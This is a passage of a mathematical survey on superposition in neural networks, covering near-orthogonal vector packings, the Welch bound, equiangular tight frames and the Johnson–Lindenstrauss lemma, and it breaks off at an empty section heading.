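# Compressed Sensing, Sparse Coding and Near-Orthogonality as the Mathematics of Superposition

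## Storing more features than there are dimensions

Superposition is the hypothesis that a neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions, by giving those properties overlapping directions and relying on few of them being present at once. The mathematics behind it is older than the hypothesis and comes from high-dimensional geometry, compressed sensing (which recovers a mostly-zero signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries) and sparse coding (which tries to learn the building blocks of such signals from data).

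When a network processes an input, each layer produces a vector of d numbers, called the layer's activation vector, h. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, puts d in the thousands for a language model and the number of concepts the model seems to represent in the millions. A feature is one of these concepts, a property of the input such as the text being in French or a picture containing a dog. Its value may be 0 or 1, or it may vary by degree.

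Most work on superposition assumes that each feature i has its own feature direction a_i, a vector in the d-dimensional space. An active feature adds its direction to the activation vector, scaled by the feature's value x_i:

h = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + x_m a_m = Ax

Here m is the number of features, x is the list of their values, and A is the d × m matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The sparse-coding term for A is the dictionary. The support is the set of features active on a given input, and x is k-sparse if at most k of its values are nonzero. Superposition concerns the case where m is larger than d and k is much smaller than m.

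Only this last step is linear. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, whether a text is in French is a complicated nonlinear function of its characters. The assumption is that feature values, once computed, add up as vectors. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, trace this additive idea to Paul Smolensky's 1990 work. To illustrate it, they gave an image model pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together. The activation vector for the combined picture was close to the sum of the other two. Ten further examples supported the effect in the activations but not in the raw pixels. The test is small and the relation approximate, but it is a fair illustration of what h = Ax asserts.

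Reading a feature back needs one more tool. The inner product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. For vectors of length 1 it equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular (orthogonal), negative if they point apart. The simplest linear readout of feature i is the inner product of h with a_i. If all directions have length 1, it comes to

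a_i · h = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (a_i · a_j) x_j

The sum on the right is interference, the contribution of other active features whose directions overlap with a_i. It vanishes if all the directions are orthogonal, but a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so some overlap is unavoidable when m > d.

### Three features in a plane

The smallest instructive case puts three features in two dimensions, with unit directions at 120° to one another:

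a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Every pair has inner product −1/2. The table shows the readouts for four inputs before and after a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Active features (value 1 each) | h | Readouts along a₁, a₂, a₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| features 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
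| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so recovery is exact at any positive value of that feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to show that recovery can be exact, but that it fails when all three features are equally active. The directions then cancel, leaving the same activation vector h as an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

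When two of the three features are active, the ReLU picks out the right pair but halves both values. Subtracting the smallest readout from all three and multiplying by 2/3 recovers the correct values, turning (1/2, 1/2, −1) into (1, 1, 0). This works because a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0, so adding the same amount to all three feature values leaves h unchanged. The two equations given by h therefore determine the three values of x only up to a common shift. If no value is negative and at least one is zero, the smallest value must be zero, which fixes the shift. The rule fails if values can be negative, because (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same h.

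How much the collision matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature is active independently on 5% of inputs, all three are active together on one input in 8,000. If each is active on 30% of inputs, all three are active together on about one in 37.

### Overlap plus recoverability

Overlapping directions are easy to come by. One could assign a million directions to a plane and recover almost nothing from it. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, therefore define superposition by two conditions on a set of features. Every feature's direction must have a nonzero inner product with that of some other feature in the set. And a decoder must exist that recovers every feature in the set to within a tolerance ε, in the sense that

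R²_i = 1 − E[(x_i − x̂_i)²] / Var(x_i) ≥ 1 − ε

where x̂_i is the decoder's estimate and E is the average over inputs. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and always guessing the feature's average value scores 0.

Under this definition, whether a set of directions counts as superposition depends on the feature statistics and the tolerance, and also on the decoder if the claim is about what a particular kind of readout can do. Suppose the three features stored in the plane take the values 0 and 1, and each is active independently with probability p. The ReLU readout then scores R² = 1 − p(1 + p)/(2(1 − p)), which is 0.97 at p = 0.05 and 0.72 at p = 0.3. Even the best possible decoder reaches only about 0.88 at p = 0.3, because it can't distinguish an input with all three features active from one with none active. With ε = 0.05, the same three directions therefore count as superposition at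 p = 0.05 but not at p = 0.3.

Elhage and colleagues give a simpler criterion, under which a linear representation exhibits superposition if AᵀA, the m × m table of all inner products between directions, is not invertible. Its rank cannot exceed d, so the criterion is met whenever m > d. The criterion does not test whether features can be recovered. A network that gives five features orthogonal directions and maps fifteen others to zero also has a non-invertible AᵀA, but nobody would call that superposition. Shi and colleagues note that the two-condition definition can also hold for a set with no more features than dimensions, such as two non-orthogonal directions in a plane. Superposition in the sense that makes the hypothesis interesting requires m > d, overlap and recovery together.

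### The 2022 report and its appeal to mathematics

The hypothesis grew out of a practical problem for interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a network do. They would like each neuron (one coordinate of a layer) to represent one property, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. Earlier work had suggested that networks might be representing more features than they have neurons. Elhage and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and Harvard, set out to show that this can happen.

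"Toy Models of Superposition" describes experiments with very small networks trained on artificial feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network compresses the vector of feature values x to h = Ax and reconstructs it as ReLU(Aᵀh + b), where b is a learned bias. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on sparsity. When features were usually active, it represented the two most important in orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Versions without the ReLU learned only as many features as they had dimensions, at every level of sparsity.

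Unlike the three directions at 120°, the pentagon produces positive interference, which a ReLU alone does not remove. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have inner product 0.31. Levine calculates that when two neighbours are active together, each therefore reads 1.31 instead of 1.

Elhage and colleagues cite two mathematical facts to argue that something similar could happen in large networks. First, a space of d dimensions has only d orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d. For this they refer to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about projections that preserve distances. Second, projecting a vector into fewer dimensions normally destroys information, but compressed sensing shows that the original can often be recovered if it is sparse. They write that these results suggest "something like this might be plausible".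 The results support little more than that, because neither is a theorem about trained networks.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also lists ways its toy network differs from compressed sensing. The network has only one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, which is much weaker than the optimisation that compressed sensing uses to recover x. The toy model defines sparsity by the probability that each entry is zero, while the theory usually counts the nonzero entries. The theory also requires a dictionary with suitable geometry, but the network learns its dictionary and may ignore some features to make others easier to recover.

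The network's decoder is weaker than the decoders used in compressed sensing, so the network should not be able to recover features that compressed sensing cannot. Elhage and colleagues use this to put an upper bound on superposition. In several standard settings, recovering k active features out of m requires the number of dimensions d to be at least a constant times k log(m/k). If every feature is active with the same probability p, then k is about pm and the requirement becomes d ≥ C·p·m·log(1/p). At fixed p, the number of features can therefore grow at most in proportion to the number of dimensions.

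That is compatible with the exponential figure because the two hold different things constant. *Distributed Representations*, a later note by one of the same researchers (Olah, 2023), says that superposition can grow exponentially with the number of neurons if only a fixed number of features are active together. Adding features as common as the existing ones raises k along with m, but adding ever rarer features can leave k almost unchanged, so m enters only through the logarithm. We can therefore learn little about a real network from the exponential count of directions without knowing how its features' frequencies fall off.

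The toy features are also independent of one another, unlike real ones. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on data recording which of 10,000 common words appear in each passage of Wikipedia text. Related words ended up with overlapping directions, and the overlap often helped. For example, "December" contributes to the readout of "Christmas", which is useful because the two words tend to occur together. The sum of overlaps in the readout formula is therefore an error only when the other active features carry no information about the one being read.

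### Rotated features are not superposed features

Polysemantic neurons are common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) cites an attempt to have GPT-4 describe the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. The short explanations GPT-4 wrote captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. Such figures could also be explained without superposition.

Suppose two features in two dimensions have the directions a₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and a₂ = (−1, 1)/√2, which are the neuron axes rotated by 45°. The first neuron then carries (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and the second carries (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. Because a₁ · a₂ = 0, the linear readouts still return x₁ and x₂ exactly, without interference, even if the features are not sparse. Olah calls this a trivial way for a representation to be distributed. Rotating all directions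 together changes what each neuron responds to but preserves every inner product, which is why the definition of superposition refers to inner products rather than neurons.

Operations like the ReLU act on each coordinate separately, which is some reason to expect features to line up with neurons. The reason is not compelling, and in some places it doesn't apply. Word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words, have no such operation attached, so one can transform all of them and undo the transformation in the next layer without changing the model's output. Chan adds a case in which mixing features is useful. A network can compute xy as (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with neurons that respond to x + y and x − y. Someone testing one input at a time would find that these neurons fire for two different features, even though the problem has exactly two features and two dimensions.

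If the features are orthogonal but not aligned with the axes, some rotation puts each one on its own axis, and methods that look for a small number of underlying variables may find that rotation. No rotation can do this when there are more features than dimensions, because there are not enough axes. Chan still expects superposition to account for a substantial share of polysemantic neurons in practice, which seems reasonable, but counting such neurons cannot establish it.

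### Room, recovery and discovery

The word "superposition" covers three mathematical questions that have separate answers. Levine takes them in their natural order.

Whether there is room for the directions is a geometric question about how many unit vectors fit into d dimensions if no two may overlap by more than a given amount. Any three unit vectors in a plane include a pair whose inner product is at least 1/2 in absolute value, and vectors spaced 120° apart attain that minimum. In high dimensions, far more vectors fit with far less overlap.

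Whether someone who knows A can recover the feature values from h depends on how many features are active together, on whether recovery must succeed for every support or only for most, and on the decoder. Having room for the features is not enough, since the three active features in the earlier example summed to zero. The decoder matters because the ReLU halved values that the better rule recovered exactly.

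An observer who doesn't know A can't always work out the feature directions from a trained network's activation vectors. In the plane, suppose exactly two of the three features are active on every input, each pair equally often, with independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Anyone who knows the directions can recover both values exactly by the subtraction rule. But the activation vectors fill a regular hexagon evenly, and the opposite directions −a₁, −a₂ and −a₃ would fill the same hexagon just as evenly, so no amount of data can distinguish the two dictionaries. If only one feature is active at a time, the points lie on three rays, which show the directions.

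## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space

A d-dimensional space can hold far more than d nearly orthogonal directions. The number depends on d and on the coherence μ, which is the largest absolute inner product between any two distinct unit vectors in the set. Every pair is within 5.7° of a right angle when μ is 0.1, and within 0.6° when μ is 0.01.

Informal accounts often leave out the tolerance μ. Simon Says' blog post *Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (2025) starts from a machine-learning paper's claim that an n-dimensional representation has about exp(n) almost orthogonal directions, for which the paper cites a brief remark by Elhage and colleagues. Levine includes μ and gives the count in d dimensions as e^Ω(μ²d), where Ω omits a constant factor in the exponent. At the widths of real models, that constant and the square on μ determine whether the count is enormous or trivial,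 so the proof is worth doing in full.

### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular

Let u be a fixed unit vector in d dimensions and v a unit vector chosen at random. Their inner product is the coordinate of v along u. If we extend u to a full set of d perpendicular axes, the squares of v's coordinates add up to 1. Since v is equally likely to point in any direction, each square averages 1/d, and the typical size of the inner product is 1/√d. It shrinks as d grows because the same total is divided among more coordinates.

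Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, describes 1/√d as the expected value of the cosine between two random directions. Strictly, it is the root mean square; the expected value is zero because positive and negative cosines are equally likely. Luisto also lists the widths of common language models. LLaMA-2 7B has d = 4,096, so two random directions typically overlap by 1/64, or 0.016. GPT-3 has d = 12,288, so the typical overlap is 0.009.

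Coherence, though, depends on the least orthogonal pair rather than a typical one, and a million directions form about 500 billion pairs.

### The packing proof

Build m vectors by flipping a fair coin for every coordinate and writing +1/√d or −1/√d. Each vector has length exactly 1. The inner product of two of them is the average of d independent signs, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such an average strays from zero, gives

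P(|a_i · a_j| ≥ μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2)

There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The probability that at least one of them fails is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound), which is m(m − 1) exp(−dμ²/2). If m is at most exp(dμ²/4), this comes to less than 1. A random draw then has some chance of success, so a set of that size with coherence below μ must exist:

m ≈ exp(dμ²/4)

With a tenth as many vectors, a random draw succeeds at least 99% of the time.

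This count grows exponentially with d, but slowly when μ is small. It doubles with every 277 extra dimensions at μ = 0.1, and with every 27,700 at μ = 0.01. At μ = 0.1, the formula doesn't give more than d directions, the number of perpendicular axes, until d reaches about 3,200.

Choosing the vectors one at a time gives a better count. There are 2^d sign vectors, and each one chosen rules out at most a fraction 2 exp(−dμ²/2) of them. We can therefore keep adding vectors until the set has at least ½ exp(dμ²/2) members, roughly half the square of the previous count. Alon (2009), in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, mentions both approaches in terms of binary codes, where two strings that differ in about half their positions correspond to two nearly perpendicular sign vectors.

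### An algebraic construction

Both arguments are weaker when μ is close to 1/√d. The blog Longest path search notes that Reed–Solomon codes, which are built from polynomials, do slightly better for some tolerances. At the widths of language models, the improvement is more than slight, as a simple version of the construction shows.

A finite field with 64 elements is a system of 64 numbers in which addition, multiplication and division obey the usual rules. Pairs (x, y) of these numbers can label the coordinates of a 4,096-dimensional space. Each polynomial p of degree at most r then gives a vector with a 1 at the 64 coordinates where y = p(x) and a 0 everywhere else. Two different polynomials agree at at most r values of x, so their vectors share at most r ones. Subtracting 1/64 from every coordinate lowers every inner product by exactly 1, so each vector has squared length 63 and two different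 vectors have an inner product between −1 and r − 1. After rescaling to unit length, the coherence is at most (r − 1)/63 for r ≥ 2. This construction gives 64^(r+1) different vectors, one for each polynomial.

The table compares the three counts for d = 4,096.

| Largest overlap allowed | Random set | One vector at a time | Polynomials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 84 | 1.1 × 10⁹ (r = 4) |
| 0.1 | 28,000 | 3.9 × 10⁸ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ (r = 7) |
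| 0.2 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 × 10³⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ (r = 13) |

These numbers are all lower bounds on how many directions fit. At μ = 0.05, the random argument guarantees only 13 directions, even though the space has 4,096 perpendicular ones, while the polynomial construction gives a billion. At μ = 0.2, the random argument already guarantees many directions, and choosing one vector at a time gives more than the polynomial construction.

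The count for random directions still matters because it describes what happens when the directions are not carefully arranged. Solving m = exp(dμ²/4) for μ gives μ = 2√(ln m / d). For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions this is 0.116, so we should expect a coherence of up to about 0.12. In a typical draw, the largest overlap is about 0.11, seven times the overlap of a typical pair.

### Testing the one-degree claim

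Popular explanations often count two directions as nearly orthogonal if they are within one degree of a right angle, and use GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions as the example. One degree means μ = sin 1° ≈ 0.0175. The exponent dμ²/4 is then 0.94, so the random argument guarantees three vectors. The tolerance is less than twice the typical overlap, so about one random pair in 19 falls outside it. Among a million random directions, that would be about 26 billion pairs.

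Still, the popular conclusion that far more than 12,288 directions fit is correct. The polynomial construction with arithmetic modulo 109 fills 109² = 11,881 coordinates, and the remaining 407 can stay at zero. Polynomials of degree at most 2 then give 109³, or about 1.3 million, vectors with no overlap above 1/108. Every pair lies within 0.53° of a right angle, which meets the tolerance. The usual argument from random vectors and exponential growth doesn't establish this result. If we relax the tolerance to 5.7° (μ = 0.1), the random argument does work and gives 2 × 10¹³ directions.

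The same holds for smaller models. For d = 768 and μ = 0.1, the random formula guarantees seven vectors. Luisto generated such sets by computer and estimates that between a thousand and a hundred thousand vectors are achievable. A construction from polynomials over a field of 27 elements gives even more, 531,441 vectors with a coherence of 0.077.

Luisto also tries to obtain the count from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which Elhage and colleagues cite for it. In 768 dimensions, with a tolerance of roughly 1/3, this approach guarantees only 13 vectors, while the sign-vector proof gives 1.8 billion. The lemma gives a much weaker bound because it controls distances within an arbitrary set of points, which a packing doesn't require.

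### The Welch bound

One way to get an upper limit on the number of directions is to surround each with a cap on the unit sphere, small enough that no two caps overlap, and divide the sphere's area by the area of one cap. Luisto works this out and finds the limit useless in high dimensions. For exactly orthogonal directions in d = 768, the true maximum is 768, but this method gives an upper limit of 7 × 10¹¹⁶. The limit is so loose because the caps leave almost all of the sphere uncovered.

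Linear algebra does much better. Let G = AᵀA be the m × m matrix of all inner products between the unit directions. It has three properties:

- Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m.
- Its rank is at most d, because A has only d rows, so at most d of those eigenvalues are nonzero.
- The sum of its squared entries equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues.

For a given total, a sum of squares is smallest when the total is spread evenly. The squared eigenvalues therefore add up to at least d(m/d)² = m²/d. The diagonal of G contributes m to the sum of squared entries, which leaves

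Σ_{i≠j} (a_i · a_j)² ≥ m²/d − m = m(m − d)/d

There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap is at least the average one. This gives the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

When m is much larger than d, the right-hand side is close to 1/√d, which is also the typical overlap of two random directions. Random directions therefore come close to the minimum average squared overlap. For a million of them in 4,096 dimensions, the expected average is only 0.4% above the minimum. A careful arrangement can reduce the worst overlaps, but it can barely reduce the average squared overlap.

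If μ is below 1/√d, rearranging the bound caps the number of vectors:

m ≤ d(1 − μ²)/(1 − dμ²)

For d = 768 and μ = 0.01, the cap is 831 directions, whereas the area argument allows 3 × 10¹¹⁸. For d = 4,096 and the same μ, the cap is 6,936, less than twice the dimension. Requiring overlaps this small at these widths leaves room for hardly any superposition, however the directions are arranged.

The number of directions that fit rises abruptly as the tolerance passes 1/√d. In 12,288 dimensions, at most about 16,000 directions fit with a tolerance of 0.25° and at most about 191,000 with a tolerance of 0.50°, but the polynomial construction fits 1.3 million within 0.53°.

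### Equiangular tight frames

The proof also shows which sets reach the Welch bound. The d nonzero eigenvalues of G must all equal m/d, which is the same as AAᵀ = (m/d)I, where I is the identity matrix. A set with this property is a tight frame. Every pair must also overlap by the same absolute amount, since otherwise the largest overlap would exceed the average. A set of unit vectors that meets both conditions is an equiangular tight frame.

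Three directions at 120° in a plane form an equiangular tight frame. The Welch bound for m = 3 and d = 2 is √(1/4) = 1/2, and the overlap of every pair has exactly that size. The pentagon from the toy network is a tight frame but is not equiangular. Shi and colleagues use it to illustrate the bound on total squared overlap, which it meets exactly at 7.5. Its overlaps have two sizes, 0.31 and 0.81, so its coherence is 0.81, well above the Welch bound of 0.61.

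No arrangement of five directions in a plane reaches 0.61, because equiangular sets have a maximum size. Suppose m different unit directions all overlap by α in absolute value, with α < 1. Turn each direction into the d × d matrix a_i a_iᵀ. These matrices are symmetric, and a symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. If we multiply two of them entry by entry and add up the results, we get (a_i · a_j)², which is 1 for a matrix with itself and α² for any other pair. Now suppose that some weighted sum of the matrices, with weights c_i, is zero. Comparing that sum with the j-th matrix gives

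(1 − α²)c_j + α² Σ_i c_i = 0

for every j. All the weights must therefore be equal, and the equation then forces them to be zero. So the matrices are linearly independent, and

m ≤ d(d + 1)/2

This cap is three directions in a plane and six in three dimensions, where the lines through opposite corners of an icosahedron reach it. Known sets also reach the cap in 7 dimensions (28 directions, overlap 1/3) and in 23 dimensions (276 directions, overlap 1/5). In 4,096 dimensions the cap is about 8.4 million. Even under the cap, most combinations of m and d have no equiangular tight frame.

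When a set has only a few more directions than dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller than 1/√d. A simplex, meaning d + 1 equally spread unit vectors, has overlaps of 1/d. Dividing the space into n perpendicular blocks of equal dimension and placing a simplex in each gives d + n directions with overlaps of at most n/d. In 4,096 dimensions, eight extra directions therefore fit with overlaps of at most about 0.002. Bukh and Cox (2018), in *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes*, study the best possible arrangement when n stays fixed and d grows. They relate it to sets of n(n + 1)/2 equiangular lines in n dimensions, the maximum possible number, and settle the cases n = 1, 2, 3, 7 and 23, where such sets exist.

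Equiangular tight frames matter for superposition mainly as an ideal. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the matrix G of such a frame as a low-rank approximation of the identity, entry by entry. A linear readout returns Gx when the feature values are x, so we want G to be close to the identity. G can't equal the identity when there are more features than dimensions, because its rank is too low.

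### Limits above 1/√d

The Welch bound approaches 1/√d from below as m grows, so it doesn't limit the number of directions if we tolerate overlaps of 1/√d or more. Alon obtains a limit in that case by raising every entry of G to a power s.

The number (a_i · a_j)^s is itself an inner product. It belongs to two longer vectors, whose coordinates are products of s coordinates of the original ones. These longer vectors still have length 1. They occupy a space of dimension

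R = (d + s − 1)! / (s! (d − 1)!)

which is roughly d^s/s! when s is small compared with √d. Their overlaps are at most μ^s, much smaller than before. The eigenvalue argument applies to them unchanged, with R in place of d and μ^s in place of μ, and gives

m ≤ R/(1 − Rμ^(2s)) whenever Rμ^(2s) < 1

Choosing s well gives Alon's rank bound, d ≥ c·ln m/(μ² ln(1/μ)) for 1/√m ≤ μ < 1/2, where c is a positive constant. Equivalently, m is at most exp(C·dμ² ln(1/μ)) for another constant C. The random construction gave exp(dμ²/4), so the two exponents differ only by a constant factor and a factor of ln(1/μ). The bound applies to the rank d of any near-identity matrix, even one whose entries are not inner products within a single set of vectors. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) rely on this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, where they let the readout vectors differ from the feature directions.

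The same calculation applies when μ = t/√d for a constant t. For large d, Rμ^(2s) is then about t^(2s)/s!. This drops below 1 for large enough s, and the s required depends on t but not on d. The number of directions is therefore at most a constant times d^s, a polynomial in the dimension. For t = 1, s = 2 is enough and the limit is about d², or 17 million directions at d = 4,096. The polynomial construction with r = 2 gives 262,144 directions at an overlap of 1/63, just above the 1/64 that corresponds to t = 1. When μ = t/√d, the random argument guarantees about exp(t²/4) directions, which doesn't grow with d. The one-degree example is such a case, with t = 1.93.

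Exponential growth therefore requires a tolerance that stays fixed as the dimension grows. For that case coding theory has sharper results. A spherical code is a set of points on a sphere with a minimum angle between any two, and engineers use such sets as signals that remain distinguishable after noise. Kabatiansky and Levenshtein proved in 1978 that for a fixed μ between 0 and 1

ln m ≤ d[(1 + δ) ln(1 + δ) − δ ln δ] + o(d), where δ = (1 − √(1 − μ²))/(2√(1 − μ²))

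and o(d) stands for a term that becomes negligible relative to d. For small μ, δ is about μ²/4 and the bracket is about (μ²/4)(1 + 2 ln(2/μ)), which has the same ln(1/μ) factor as Alon's bound. At μ = 0.1 the bracket comes to 0.0176 per dimension. Choosing vectors one at a time achieves 0.005, so the best possible growth rate at that tolerance is known to within a factor of about 3.5.

That theorem describes growth rates and is easy to misuse at a particular width. With d = 4,096 and μ = 1/21, the formula without its o(d) term gives 3.6 × 10⁸ directions, while the polynomial construction gives 1.1 × 10⁹ at the same width and coherence. The construction doesn't contradict the theorem, because the o(d) term, which the theorem leaves unspecified, is too large to drop here.

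### From pairs to sums

At a tolerance of 0.1, even a random arrangement fits more directions than dimensions in a model of width 4,096, and a good one fits far more. These counts consider only pairs of directions, but every active feature contributes interference, and small overlaps can add up. Garg and colleagues' basic construction therefore requires every overlap to stay below ε/k, so that k active features with values of at most 1 can't shift a readout by more than ε. The tolerance needed thus depends on how many features are active together, which a packing count doesn't take into account.

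Active features can also cancel completely, as the three in the plane did, even when every pair is nearly perpendicular. The billion polynomial directions in 4,096 dimensions include 64 that do this, the constant polynomials, one for each value of y. Before the subtraction, exactly one of their vectors has a 1 at each coordinate, so they sum to 1 there. Subtracting 1/64 from every coordinate of each vector makes the sum zero everywhere. Any two of these directions have an inner product of −1/63, which is within one degree of a right angle. Yet if all 64 features are active with equal values, the activation vector is zero, just as it is when no feature is active.

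## Random projections that preserve distances

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) covers sums of feature directions as well as single directions, if we list those sums in advance.

The lemma concerns n points in a space of D dimensions and a map f into a smaller space of d dimensions. Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, give a version with explicit constants. For any ε between 0 and 1, and any n points, some map f satisfies

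(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖²

for every pair of points u and v, as long as

d ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

The condition does not depend on the original dimension D. For superposition, D is the number of features m, each point is a list x of feature values, and f(x) = Ax is the activation vector.

### The proof

Dasgupta and Gupta project the points onto a random subspace. Anupam Gupta's lecture notes *Dimension Reduction and the JL Lemma* use a random matrix instead, which is easier to follow. The entries of the d × D matrix M are independent draws from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and f(x) = Mx/√d. Because f is linear, f(u) − f(v) = f(u − v), so for each pair of points u and v, f should preserve the length of u − v, which we can rescale to a unit vector w.

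Each coordinate of Mw is a sum of independent normal variables with weights w_j, so it is normal with mean 0 and variance Σ w_j² = 1. The squared length Z = ‖f(w)‖² is the average of the squares of d such variables, so its expected value is 1.

To see how far Z strays from 1, take any t between 0 and 1/2 and apply Markov's inequality (a nonnegative variable exceeds c with probability at most its mean divided by c) to exp(tdZ). The mean of exp(tG²) for a standard normal G is 1/√(1 − 2t), which gives

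P(Z ≥ 1 + ε) ≤ [exp(−t(1 + ε)) / √(1 − 2t)]^d

The right-hand side is smallest at t = ε/(2(1 + ε)), where it equals exp(−(d/2)(ε − ln(1 + ε))). Since ln(1 + ε) is at most ε − ε²/2 + ε³/3, this minimum is at most exp(−(d/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3)). A similar calculation bounds the probability that Z is at most 1 − ε by exp(−dε²/4), which is smaller. With d as in the lemma, each probability is at most 1/n².

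There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of points, and each fails with probability at most 2/n². By the union bound, the probability that any pair fails is at most 1 − 1/n, so some matrix works for every pair. This guarantees only a 1/n chance that a single random draw succeeds, but for a million points, using one-sixth more dimensions raises the guaranteed chance to 99%.

The construction does not depend on the points, so we can draw the matrix before we know what they are (Gupta's notes).

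### The dimension for a million points

Some authors state the lemma for squared distances and others for distances, which makes a large difference to the numbers. Phillips (2015), in *Random Projections and Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, uses distances. An error of at most 10% in a distance allows its square to shrink by 19%, so a larger ε will do. For a million points, Dasgupta and Gupta's formula gives these dimensions:

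| Allowed error | In squared distances | In distances |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,842 | 3,506 |
| 20% | 3,189 | 1,123 |

The number of points has little effect on the required dimension. Going from a million points to a trillion doubles it, while halving the allowed error in squared distances from 20% to 10% multiplies it by 3.7. Phillips calls the 1/ε² factor "quite onerous" and suggests the method for data with more than 100,000 dimensions, if a target dimension above 500 is acceptable.

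### From distances to inner products

Linear readouts use inner products, which we can compute from lengths by the polarization identity:

2 u·v = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − ‖u − v‖²

If the list of points includes the origin, every length on the right is a distance between listed points. The lemma then limits the error in f(u)·f(v) to (ε/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + ‖u − v‖²).

Now apply this to the origin and the m basis vectors e_i, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The image of e_i is the feature direction a_i. The basis vectors have length 1, squared distance 2 and inner product 0, so

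|a_i · a_j| ≤ 2ε

The squared length of each a_i lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so after rescaling to unit length the coherence is at most 2ε/(1 − ε). A million features with ε = 0.1 therefore fit into 11,842 dimensions with coherence at most 0.22. This bound is loose, since the sign vectors used for the packing count achieve about 0.07 in the same number of dimensions. It is loose partly because the errors in the identity's three squared lengths can add up. Including the negatives −e_i in the list halves the bound on the inner products to ε, because it lets us use 4 u·v = ‖u + v‖² − ‖u − v‖² instead. For a million features, this requires only 5% more dimensions.

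### Why the logarithm and the square are necessary

A cleverer map, perhaps a nonlinear one, might seem able to manage with fewer dimensions. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, prove that none can do so for every set of points. For any ε between 1/min(n, D)^0.4999 and 1, there are n points in D dimensions that require

d ≥ c · ln n / ε²

for some positive constant c, whatever map we choose.

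Their difficult points include the origin, the basis vectors, and many sums of the form y_S = (1/√k) Σ_{i∈S} e_i, where S is a set of k = 1/(256ε²) features. In terms of superposition, each sum can be interpreted as an input with k equally active features, scaled to length 1. Its inner product with e_i is 16ε if feature i is active and 0 if it is not. A map that satisfies the lemma changes these inner products by at most 4ε, so the values for active and inactive features still differ by at least 8ε, and we can tell from the images which features are active.

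Larsen and Nelson then count the bits needed to specify a set S of k features out of m, which is at least k log₂(m/k). Once we have recorded approximate images of the basis vectors, a number of bits proportional to d is enough to record each further image accurately enough to read off its set S. The dimension d must therefore be at least a constant times k log(m/k), which has the same form as the compressed-sensing bound that Elhage and colleagues applied to superposition. Substituting for k gives a lower bound of log(ε²m)/ε², up to constants.

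Nearly orthogonal directions alone would not have been hard enough to compress. Larsen and Nelson note that when ε is very small, constructions from Reed–Solomon codes fit such directions into fewer dimensions than the lemma gives. The 1.3 million polynomial directions fit in 12,288 dimensions, but for overlaps as small as theirs the lemma gives about 1.4 million, more than one per direction. The extra dimensions are needed to preserve distances for every possible list of points, including lists with many sparse sums.

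When ε is close to 1/√n, the factor ln n in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss bound is larger than necessary. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proves that a constant times log(2 + ε²n)/ε² dimensions always suffice, as Larsen and Nelson had conjectured. Alon and Klartag had already shown that, apart from the constant, no smaller number works for all sets (unless D or n − 1 is itself smaller). Jain's map is linear but depends on the points. The construction starts from the identity matrix and repeatedly halves the rank while keeping the squared length of every difference between points nearly unchanged. If ε²n is about ln n, the new bound reduces the required dimension from roughly n to n ln ln n / ln n. At ε = 0.1 and a million points, the logarithm falls only from 13.8 to 9.2, and the unspecified constant could easily outweigh that reduction.

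### Unlisted inputs and missing decoders

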